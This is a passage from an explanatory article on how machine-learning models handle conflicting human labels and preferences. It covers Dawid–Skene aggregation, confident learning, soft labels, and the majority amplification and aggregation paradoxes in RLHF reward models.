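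Independent data supports the narrower claim that lidar supplies information that current camera software misses. In the study by Cao and colleagues, adding the lidar detector raised the share of objects found by at least one detector from 46.4% to 68.8%. The study used published research detectors, not Tesla's or Waymo's, and these figures leave out false alarms, which are the other half of Musk's argument. Settling the matter would require driving a camera-only system and a fused system, each as good as its designers could make it, on the same routes in all weathers, and counting both missed objects and needless braking. Even that would only compare the software available at the time. Stocktwits reports that Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive of Uber, whose partners all combine sensors, thinks a camera-only car with superhuman safety will be very difficult to build in the near term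 but possible eventually.

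## What does a model learn from labels that contradict each other?

The detectors that combine cameras and lidar learn from boxes drawn by people, who do not always label the same scene the same way. Standard training teaches the model to reproduce the proportions of the conflicting labels rather than resolve the conflicts.

Suppose 100 annotators look at one blurry photo, and 60 label it "cat" and 40 label it "dog". An image classifier gives "cat" a probability *q* and "dog" the rest, 1 − *q*. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, which for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave it. The average over the 100 labels is

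*L*(*q*) = −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*).

The slope is zero where 0.6 ÷ *q* = 0.4 ÷ (1 − *q*), so the loss is lowest at *q* = 0.6, where it is 0.67. It rises to 0.98 at *q* = 0.9 and 1.85 at *q* = 0.99, because the 40 "dog" labels add much more loss as *q* nears 1. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove the general version in *Same Target, Different Basins*. The average slope of the loss with respect to the classifier's scores is the difference between the classifier's prediction and the annotators' proportions, so it is zero only when the two match.

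A system that must give a single answer normally picks the most probable one, so this classifier always answers "cat". The 40 "dog" labels lower its stated confidence but don't change its answer.

The classifier copies the proportions of the labels instead of weighing them as evidence. If the photo shows one animal and each annotator is independently right 60% of the time, each label shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5 under Bayes' rule. A lead of 20 "cat" labels then gives odds of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, that the animal is a cat. That is a probability of 99.97%, but the classifier outputs 60%.

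The loss depends only on the number of labels of each kind, so its lowest point passes the order test. But if a software fault enters every "dog" label twice, that point moves to 60 ÷ 140, or 0.43, and the answer changes to "dog". Swapping the experts and the novices among the annotators does not move it, because the loss does not include who gave each label. Most datasets have only one or a few labels per photo, so the network averages across photos that it cannot tell apart. A large network that trains for long enough may instead memorise each label, right or wrong.

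### Majority vote and the Dawid–Skene method

The most common remedy, according to Cabitza and colleagues, is to take a majority vote before training. The blurry photo is then labelled "cat", and training pushes the classifier's probability for "cat" towards 1. A majority vote comes close to the Bayesian answer when there are many equally good annotators, but it can be less accurate than the best annotator when there are only a few and some are better than others. For example, if one annotator is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 79% of the time.

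A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), three annotators labelled Arabic comments as sexist or not, and every model tested had its errors concentrated on the comments they disagreed on. Nineteen comments made derogatory generalisations about women but had a majority label of "not sexist". One annotator had labelled 14 of these sexist, so a model that agreed with that annotator would be marked wrong on those comments.

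The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a better way of combining labels in 1979. As *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts, they wanted to recover patients' true responses from the answers on record. Their method estimates the true labels and the annotators' reliability in turn:

1. Take a first guess at the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the guess, and estimate how often that annotator gives each label for each true class.
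3. Use these rates in Bayes' rule to compute a new probability for every possible true label of every item.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the rates have settled at 90% for the first annotator and 60% for the other two, and cats and dogs are equally common. If the first annotator labels a photo "cat" and the other two label it "dog", the odds of a cat are (0.9 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (0.6 ÷ 0.4)², or 9 ÷ 2.25, which is 4 to 1. The first annotator's label outweighs the other two, and the probability of a cat is 0.8. In the next round, this photo counts as 0.8 of a correct label for the first annotator and 0.2 for each of the others.

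It may seem odd that anyone can measure accuracy without knowing a single true label. The information comes from how often the annotators agree. If each is equally accurate on cats and dogs, write *d* for twice an annotator's accuracy minus 1, and *c* for twice a pair's agreement rate minus 1. With independent errors, *c*₁₂ = *d*₁*d*₂ and likewise for the other pairs, so

*d*₁² = *c*₁₂*c*₁₃ ÷ *c*₂₃.

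Two annotators give only one agreement rate, which is not enough to estimate two unknown accuracies. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that three annotators are enough for the full method, provided that they are informative and their errors are independent. The method also requires the assumption that the annotators are better than chance, because the agreement rates would be the same if every annotator's accuracy and error rate were swapped.

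Dawid–Skene works well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three annotators per item, drawn from a pool of experts and mediocre annotators. Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7% of the true labels, compared with 85.4% for majority vote. When annotators made different errors on different classes, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% and majority vote 79.4%. For example, a radiologist who marks every doubtful shadow as a tumour deserves more trust when reporting no tumour. A method can use this difference only if it estimates separate error rates for each class, as Dawid–Skene does.

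### When annotators share a bias

Now suppose the two 60% annotators follow the same misleading guide and always give the same label. The first annotator's accuracy is unchanged. The table applies the formula above to both cases.

| | Independent errors | Second and third always agree |
|---|---|---|
| First agrees with second | 58% | 58% |
| First agrees with third | 58% | 58% |
| Second agrees with third | 52% | 100% |
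| Estimated accuracy of the first | 90% | 58% |
| Estimated accuracy of the second and third | 60% | 100% |

Because the pair always agree, Dawid–Skene estimates that both are perfectly accurate and uses their label every time. Its labels are right 60% of the time, even though one annotator was right 90% of the time. More photos would make the wrong accuracy estimates more precise without correcting them.

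Errors that overlap only partly do less damage, but they can remove Dawid–Skene's advantage over majority vote. Kohli tested both methods on the nine language models whose judgments were worth about two independent votes. On the three sets of sentence pairs, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7%, 77.6% and 89.5%, and majority vote scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%. When all nine models agreed on a pair in the first set, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. People share errors too, though less. Kohli estimates that ten human labels for the same sentences were worth four to six independent ones.

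Some later methods try to model the overlap. GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, adds a difficulty score for each item, so that agreement on easy items counts less in an annotator's favour. This would not have helped Kohli's panel much, because differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of its 22-percentage-point shortfall from the accuracy that independent errors would have given. *JABER* (2026) goes further by tracking both the chance that a label is correct and the chance that the judges share a lasting bias, so agreement does not automatically raise confidence. A simpler safeguard is to check a small sample against the truth. In the example above, checking 50 photos of known animals would show that the first annotator was right on about 45 and the pair on about 30.

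### Finding wrong labels with a model's predictions

Many datasets keep only one label per item, so developers can't compare annotators. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) combines earlier ideas into a method that compares the labels with a model's predictions instead. The model must not have trained on the labels it is used to check, so a developer can split the data into five parts, train on four, predict the fifth, and repeat until each part has been predicted.

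The method then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives the class on items with that label. If the threshold for "dog" is 0.7, a photo labelled "cat" counts as a probable dog when the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.75, but not at 0.65, even though "dog" is still the most probable class. Classes on which the model is overconfident get higher thresholds. Counting these cases gives an estimate of how many dogs are labelled "cat" and how many cats are labelled "dog". The developer removes the items most likely to be mislabelled and trains the model again.

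Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) made the method well known by auditing ten popular test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. Human checkers agreed that 51% of the labels the method flagged were wrong, so removing every flagged item would have discarded about as many good labels as bad ones.

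That audit could not show how many errors the method had missed, because people checked only the flagged items. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reviewed all 400,000 labels in a collection of scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Each label assigns a page to one of 16 types, such as letter, memo or invoice. In the test portion, 11.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful. Confident learning, run with eleven models, estimated between 2.0% and 6.0% and flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels. Flagging every page where the model's prediction differed from the label found 23.5% to 38.4% of them, and its flags were right about as often as those from confident learning.

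The most accurate model found the fewest errors, probably because the errors were systematic. Of the 3,878 pages the review moved out of "letter", 3,253 were memos. When so many memos are labelled "letter", cross-entropy trains the model to call such memos letters, so its prediction matches the wrong label. Confident learning assumes that errors depend only on an item's true class. If memos of one layout are almost always mislabelled, that assumption fails and the labels don't reveal the conflict.

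Newer methods for finding wrong labels need less computation but still rely on the model. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) checks 5,000 examples in 14 seconds using only the finished model, while confident learning needs four more training runs and about 23 minutes. It also separated right from wrong labels better than confident learning when the errors were mostly in one direction.

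### Training on the full spread of labels

A developer can also keep the conflict and train on a soft label, which for the blurry photo is 0.6 "cat" and 0.4 "dog". By the argument at the start of the section, the prediction that minimizes the loss is the same as when training on all 100 labels separately. The developer uses these proportions as the target because they are a good estimate of how people will label the photo, even though they are a poor estimate of which animal is in it.

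Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared the approaches on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photos with many human labels each. They scored the models on new photos by the cross-entropy between the predictions and the annotators' proportions, where lower is better. Training on the majority vote gave a score of 0.728, and training on soft labels gave 0.510. Accuracy rose only from 85.7% to 86.9%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 7.0 to 1.9 percentage points. Showing the network one randomly chosen vote per photo in each pass worked as well as soft labels, and changing the order of the votes made no clear difference. When they gave each photo another photo's votes, accuracy fell to 12%, so the benefit did not come from adding uncertainty in general.

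The number of votes matters, since five votes can only express proportions in steps of 20%. With five votes per photo, soft labels scored 0.586 and random single votes scored 0.560. The single votes probably keep the network from fitting those crude proportions too closely, but the comparison used only five runs per method.

Soft labels help most where items are ambiguous. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), correcting the majority label improved accuracy on a set of ambiguous images, and soft labels then added another 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points. But *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that matching the annotators' proportions does not guarantee good decisions. If 40% of radiologists see a tumour, a model that outputs 0.4 correctly predicts how the radiologists split, but that output does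 not settle whether the patient has a tumour.

### Is disagreement information or error?

Cabitza and colleagues argue for keeping disagreement in the data, a position they call perspectivism. In the weak version, developers collect several labels per item but may still reduce them to one. In the strong version, they keep all the labels through training and testing. Cabitza and colleagues argue that the majority label may represent hardly anyone. In an emotion recognition study they cite, the average annotator agreed with the majority less than half the time. They also argue that experts can be a minority on hard cases, in which case a majority vote discards the best labels. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) adds that a model trained on single labels learns to make confident predictions on cases that people find unclear.

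Some disagreement between labels is error, and a model that learns the full spread of labels learns the errors too. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes VariErr, a dataset intended to separate errors from real differences in interpretation. Four annotators judged how 500 pairs of sentences relate and gave a reason for every label. They then reviewed all 1,933 labels and reasons, including their own, and judged whether each was valid. A label that its own annotator rejects is probably an error, while one that survives the review is better evidence of a real difference in interpretation.

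Some labels, such as those on the tobacco pages, are hard to class as either errors or real differences. The original release had no written definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach had to supply their own before they could call a label wrong. Under a looser definition of a letter, some of the memos labeled as letters would have been correct. Whether a disagreement is an error depends partly on whether anyone told the annotators what the categories meant.

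### Which systems predict disagreement best?

Fifteen teams entered the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition, which tested whether systems could predict both the spread of labels for an item and the label each annotator would give. The table shows the errors on individual annotators' labels. For the irony and sentence-pair tasks, the error is the share of wrong predictions. For the other two tasks, which used rating scales, it is the average distance from the annotator's rating, as a share of the scale.

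| Task | Annotators | Always predicting the most common label | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, nine languages | 506 | 31.6% | 28.9% (Opt-ICL) |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 23.9% | 15.6% (Opt-ICL) |
| Same question in other words? | 4 | 36.2% | 8.0% (twinhter) |
| How two sentences relate | 4 | 34.5% | 12.4% (twinhter) |

Opt-ICL came first overall in both parts of the competition. Its developers trained a large language model on more than 40 datasets with recorded disagreement, trained it further on each competition dataset, and then put as many of an annotator's earlier labels as possible into the prompt. A much smaller model, twinhter, which takes a text and information about the annotator as input, won on the dataset where the same four people had labelled every item and explained their choices. All three leading systems first predicted each annotator's labels, then added up those predictions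 to get the spread of labels.

Examples of an annotator's earlier labels gave Opt-ICL large gains, while age, gender and similar details had a negligible effect. This favours treating annotators as individuals rather than as representatives of a group, although another team got some benefit from nationality and ethnicity with a smaller model.

On irony, the best system beat the simplest possible guess by less than three percentage points. The large gains came on the two datasets with written reasons, and those reasons probably account for much of the difference. Every annotator in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not measure how well a system predicts the labels of annotators it has not seen. For the sentence pairs, the organisers used the VariErr labels from before the review, so a system earned credit for predicting mistakes as well as genuine disagreements.

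### Contradictions in a language model's training text

Language models learn by predicting the next word of their training text, and the loss is again cross-entropy. If 60 pages give a singer's birthplace as Paris, 40 give it as Lyon and nothing else distinguishes the pages, the loss is lowest when the model assigns Paris a probability of 0.6 and Lyon 0.4. Yet language models often assign a higher probability to the true statement. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested when training alone produces this tendency.

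Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these proportions would put 50% of the probability on the correct solution and spread the rest over the possible wrong ones. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59.0% on the correct solution, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When one false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the share was 43.5% to 48.8% at every size, and it fell below 50% mostly because the wrong solutions were shorter. With a different false rule, which changed only the first multiplication, the correct solution was slightly favored, so the consistency of the errors may not be the only thing that matters.

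Scoring such tests by one-to-one comparison can make a model's preference for truth look much stronger. If half the training answers are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten errors, a model that merely copies those proportions gives the correct answer 50% and each error 5%, so the correct answer wins every comparison. On this kind of measure, the same 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution 87.4% of the time. Much as with annotators, scattered errors divide the probability among themselves, but being false does not by itself make a model less likely to prefer a claim that many pages repeat in the same form.

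In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for such conflicts inside language models, in what the models know from training. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that gave different universities or employers. They trained four existing models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on these texts, and trained a second copy of each on a version without the contradictions. They then read off the prediction that each layer would make if it were the last. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, both copies became steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, the copy trained without contradictions kept growing more certain, while in the other, probability shifted towards the competing answer. The other three models also showed the conflict only in their last few layers.

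The team next tried to switch the model's answer from one stored fact to the other by changing the activity of attention heads, small components that carry information between words. The best method overall amplified the 30 heads that contributed most to the wanted answer. Depending on the model, it switched the answer in 84% to 99% of cases for invented people, but in only 48% to 78% for real people and events. Leaving out heads that supported both answers raised the range for real subjects to 56–87%. Fewer heads supported just one answer for real subjects, probably because both answers had already appeared in the models' original training text. The conflicts about real subjects were still partly artificial, since the researchers created them by training the models on altered facts.

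Switching the model's answer also doesn't resolve the contradiction, because the researchers decided in advance which answer to promote, and the method would promote a false one just as easily. They found no set of attention heads that handled conflicts in general. Changing the heads that mattered most often switched the answer for real subjects in 3% to 29% of cases. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate parts of the network retrieve the competing facts and that the answer depends on which part the prompt activates more strongly. If so, the same model can give different answers to two wordings of the same question.

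## What does a system learn from people who want different things?

Training on conflicting labels teaches a model to predict how people label things. Training a chatbot on preferences adds another step, in which the chatbot learns to produce the answers that a reward model scores highest. If people split 60–40 between two answers, the reward model records the split accurately, but the chatbot then learns to give the more popular answer almost always.

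### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. The Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts the gap between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

*P*(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

When the scores are equal, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 50%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the same cross-entropy loss as for the blurry photo, so if 60% of annotators prefer A, the loss is lowest when the predicted chance is also 60%. This requires A's score to be higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.405.

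Comparisons between answers reveal only the gaps between their scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 5 to every answer's score changes no prediction. The gap also depends on how many people chose answer A over answer B, not on how much they cared. If everyone slightly prefers A, the best-fitting gap grows without limit, but if people split 60–40 and both sides feel strongly, the gap is 0.405.

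### How training turns 60% into 98%

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Without the penalty, the chatbot could learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from the original model's.

Suppose the original chatbot is equally likely to give A or B, and let *q* be the new probability of A. Training maximises

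*q* *r*A + (1 − *q*) *r*B − β[*q* ln 2*q* + (1 − *q*) ln 2(1 − *q*)].

The slope is zero where *r*A − *r*B = β ln(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)), so the new odds of A are e^((*r*A − *r*B) ÷ β). When *r*A − *r*B is 0.405 and β is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general version and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The result also holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The table assumes even starting odds.

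| Annotators who prefer A | Reward gap | Chatbot gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.040 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 1.386 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

These are the end points of training, which real runs may not reach, but the narrowing also appears in practice. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for a hundred short stories about a doctor and a relative, it kept reusing the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship.

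Whether the amplification does harm depends on why people disagreed. Bayes' rule would give odds of 58 to 1 if ten independent sources, each right 60% of the time, all reported A. If one answer is better and the annotators who chose the other made random mistakes, moving well past 60% is reasonable. However, the ten comes from dividing 1 by β, which developers choose to keep training stable, regardless of how many people voted or whether their errors were independent. And if the 40% simply like B better, no amount of evidence justifies moving to 98%.

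Slocum and colleagues' remedy splits the penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the chatbot near the original model. With the weight on variety set to 1, a 60–40 preference produces 60–40 outputs in the example. In their experiments, a weight between 1 and the standard setting worked best, because quality fell when the outputs became too varied. They suspect noise in the data is one reason. Raters in their dataset disagreed 37% of the time, probably often by accident, and a chatbot that reproduces every split reproduces the accidental ones too. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a similar remedy, but only for requests with no single correct answer, so someone must identify those requests first.

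### When no ranking fits the votes

With three or more answers, the majority preferences may not form a ranking at all. Suppose annotators fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model gives each option a single score, and no set of scores can match all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The fitted model gives all three the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair, even though two thirds of annotators favor one option in each pair.

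In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if there are no ties, scores that match every majority exist exactly when there is no such cycle. When they drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, about 6% of the draws contained a cycle. They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, but the proof assumes that people draw their rankings independently from one random distribution. Real annotators may agree much more than that about which answers are bad. A cycle among three poor answers also matters little if a fourth answer beats all three.

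An alternative called Nash learning uses no scores. It trains two chatbots against each other, each to give answers that people prefer to the other's. In the example above, the best strategy is to give A, B and C a third of the time each, which conveys the lack of consensus. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that a single chosen answer cannot do this. But Liu and colleagues show that if one answer beats every other by majority, Nash learning without a drift penalty settles on that answer alone. A 51% majority then determines the answer every time, so the method handles cycles but does not generally protect minorities.

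### Hidden context and the Borda count

Pooled comparisons can produce a surprising winner even without a cycle. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the effects of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. It might be the annotator's identity or income, or which of two sets of instructions they were following.

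When people want different things, Bradley–Terry training provably ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and that annotators are equally likely to see any pair. If 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then B scores 70% and A scores 60%, so training ranks B first even though most people prefer A.

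| Answer | Compared with its rivals | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% prefer it to B, 60% to C | 0.60 |
| B | 40% prefer it to A, 100% to C | 0.70 |
| C | 40% prefer it to A, 0% to B | 0.20 |

B gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to both of the others. The fitted scores predict that about 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Without C, A would have won, so an answer that nobody ranks first can decide which of the other two the chatbot gives. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences: if A's supporters falsely ranked C above B, B's count would fall to 0.40 and A would win.

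Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a more practical example, a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Say the information is worth −1 point to the 80% of users who find it a slight nuisance and 10 points to the other 20%. Including it gains 1.2 points per user on average, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If the information were worth only 1 point to the low-income students, including it would lose 0.6 points per user on average, but the comparisons would look the same. Collecting more comparisons therefore cannot show which case is real. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any method that learns from comparisons alone.

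Pooling works better when the hidden context is just random error. If the errors have the same distribution for every answer and some mild conditions hold, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit.

### What the ratings contain

Those proofs assume that people have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tested this assumption by looking for annotators who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which someone gave the same answer from the same model two ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average difference was 35 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

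The researchers judged from their own reading that 25 of the 44 exchanges contained nothing to have a preference about, and that in another 14, annotators had probably formed their preferences on the spot. For example, a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. The cases do not show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. For near-identical exchanges in PRISM, the paper gives a rate of 20% in one place and 55% in another.

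Their second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a clearer rate. They used it to apply the wording test to people, with three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. Annotators rated how harmful each prompt was, and 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, while 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to one version of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other. Three pairs are too few to show how often this happens with other prompts.

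The format of the question can also create disagreement. For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge three chatbot answers to each of 107 prompts about local issues, with three people judging each prompt. Participants marked each answer as acceptable or not, instead of choosing a winner. They accepted more than one answer 70% of the time. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three judges, so keeping only a winner would have discarded an answer that most judges accepted.

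That figure is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints among the discarded answers than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each judgment had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of "acceptable", about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-backed answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For instance, participants accepted one losing answer about showing solidarity with Gaza at work because it weighed moral principle against career obligations. The study does show that choosing one answer over another need not mean rejecting the other. On 41% of the prompts, no single answer won, so a tie-break would have decided which answer to train on.

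### Weighting annotators by reliability

One response to inconsistent annotators is to give them less influence. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the Dawid–Skene method to preferences. Their version also gives pairs more weight in training when reliable annotators agree on them. They added it to DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, and tested it on MultiPref (10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators) and HelpSteer2 (11,824 comparisons). The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, with and without reliability weighting.

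| Data and model | DPO | SimPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama 3 8B | 43.7 → 46.6 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 51.9 → 53.1 |
| MultiPref, Qwen2.5 7B | 78.2 → 77.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B | 35.0 → 36.7 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 40.0 → 41.8 |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5 7B | 74.8 → 76.9 | 56.7 → 64.9 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

With two further measures from another benchmark included, 32 of 36 scores rose, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount, and four fell. The largest gain on Arena-Hard, from 6.1 to 26.1, was for a model that ordinary SimPO training had badly damaged. Its score was still below the 36.9 it had before any preference training.

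Part of the improvement may come from training on fewer disputed pairs. Training excludes ties, and the method classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple average. Dropping the pairs that annotators felt least sure about raised Llama's DPO score on Arena-Hard from 43.7 to 45.2, about half of the full method's gain.

The method also assumes that every pair has one true preference behind it. Zhang and colleagues examined the same two datasets and found that differences in taste or unclear requests contributed to most of the disagreements. The benchmark cannot show whether people with minority preferences were served worse, because a language model judges the responses. When Zhang and colleagues tried Arena-Hard's judging prompt on MultiPref, it produced a winner about as often for pairs on which annotators disagreed (74%) as for pairs on which they clearly agreed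 (73%). A chatbot that learned the majority's taste more thoroughly could therefore score higher without serving anyone else better.

### Learning a spread of rewards

A reward model can instead predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range where people disagree more. This differs from training an ensemble of reward models, whose scores may also diverge because there is too little data. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two without marking which was which. The drop showed that the model's input lacked information that affected the annotators' choices.

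They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer did so in 32% of cases when they compared average scores, but in 13% when they compared scores near the bottom of each range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The safety improvement therefore came from judging each answer by its harshest plausible score, not from predicting a range alone. That approach suits dangerous requests, but on matters of taste it would let a few people who hate an answer veto it.

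Predicting where people will disagree is also hard. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could tell a pair of answers that divided people from one that did not, where guessing is right 50% of the time. On MultiPref, standard reward models scored 40% to 49%. The best model that predicted a spread of scores reached 62%, and it was no less accurate at predicting which answer people preferred. On HelpSteer2, the best such model reached 65%, but it predicted preferences correctly 66% of the time, compared with 68% for a standard model. Even a perfect score on this test would show only that people disagree, not which people prefer which answer.

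### Separate rewards for groups

If the 60% and the 40% are two recognisable groups, a developer can train a reward model for each and give every user the answer their group prefers. This removes the conflict, but the developer needs to know which group each annotator and user belongs to, and each reward model has less data to learn from. People within a group also differ, as the results of the competition on predicting disagreement suggested. Zhang and colleagues add that earlier tests of personalised reward models relied on simulated disagreements, whose causes and frequencies the testers had chosen.

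Sometimes everybody has to get the same answer, as in a public notice. A developer can then choose the answer under which the worst-off group does best, the approach behind MaxMin-RLHF, which Chua and colleagues mention. Suppose answer X is worth 10 points to each person in a group with 90% of the users and 2 points to each of the remaining 10%, while answer Y is worth 5 and 3. This approach selects Y, which gives each person in the small group 1 more point than X would and each person in the large group 5 fewer.

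If the scores come from comparisons, the data shows only the gaps between each group's scores, so adding 10 to all of the small group's scores would fit its choices equally well. X would then be worth 10 to the large group and 12 to the small one, and Y would be worth 5 and 13. The large group would have the lower score under either option, so the rule would choose X. The developer has to decide how to line up the two scales, because the data doesn't determine it.

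### Careless or sincere?

All these methods work better if the developer can tell a careless annotator from one who sincerely disagrees with the majority. The developer can't do this by measuring how often each annotator agrees with the majority. For example, three annotators might be comparing pairs of answers. The first clicks at random, and so agrees with the majority about half the time. The second is careful and also agrees on half the pairs, but on the other half prefers short answers where the majority prefers long ones. The third is equally careful but misread the instructions and thinks the task is to choose the shorter answer.

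| Annotator | Agrees with the majority | Gives the same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers short answers | 50% | Nearly always |
| Misread the instructions | 50% | Nearly always |

If there are only two choices and no ties, a method like Huang and colleagues' assigns all three about the same reliability and gives them almost no weight. An annotator who opposed the majority on nearly every pair would fare even worse, because the method would treat this person as usually wrong and count a vote for B as evidence for A.

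A developer can easily detect the random clicker by repeating questions. If the developer repeats ten comparisons and requires at least eight matching answers, about 5% of random clickers pass, compared with 93% of annotators who repeat their choices 90% of the time. Repetition doesn't separate the second annotator from the third, because someone who misunderstands can still give the same answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about people who read "helpful" as "informative" and people who read it as "emotionally supportive". To tell them apart, the developer has to ask annotators for their reasons.

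Unless annotators rate the same item more than once, a measure of their inconsistency can end up measuring their opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues studied how inconsistent annotators affect harm ratings by looking at how much each person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, relative to that person's ratings in general. The steadier half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and the researchers report that filtering out the others changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that unstable judgments bias the results towards leniency. But someone who rates a mild question about drugs 10 and a dangerous one 90 varies a lot without being inconsistent, while someone who rates both 90 looks steady. The filter may therefore have removed people who drew finer distinctions or had a higher threshold for harm, so although the study shows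 that the choice of annotators matters, it doesn't show that the steadier ones were right.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to estimate a separate correct label for each group, along with how often each annotator answers carelessly, ignoring the question. An annotator who often disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group keeps a good reliability score. The researchers tested the model on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. As the groups disagreed on more items, Dawid–Skene and four other standard methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's view, while NUTMEG recovered most of it and remained accurate for the majority. Its reliability estimates correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for the most similar older method.

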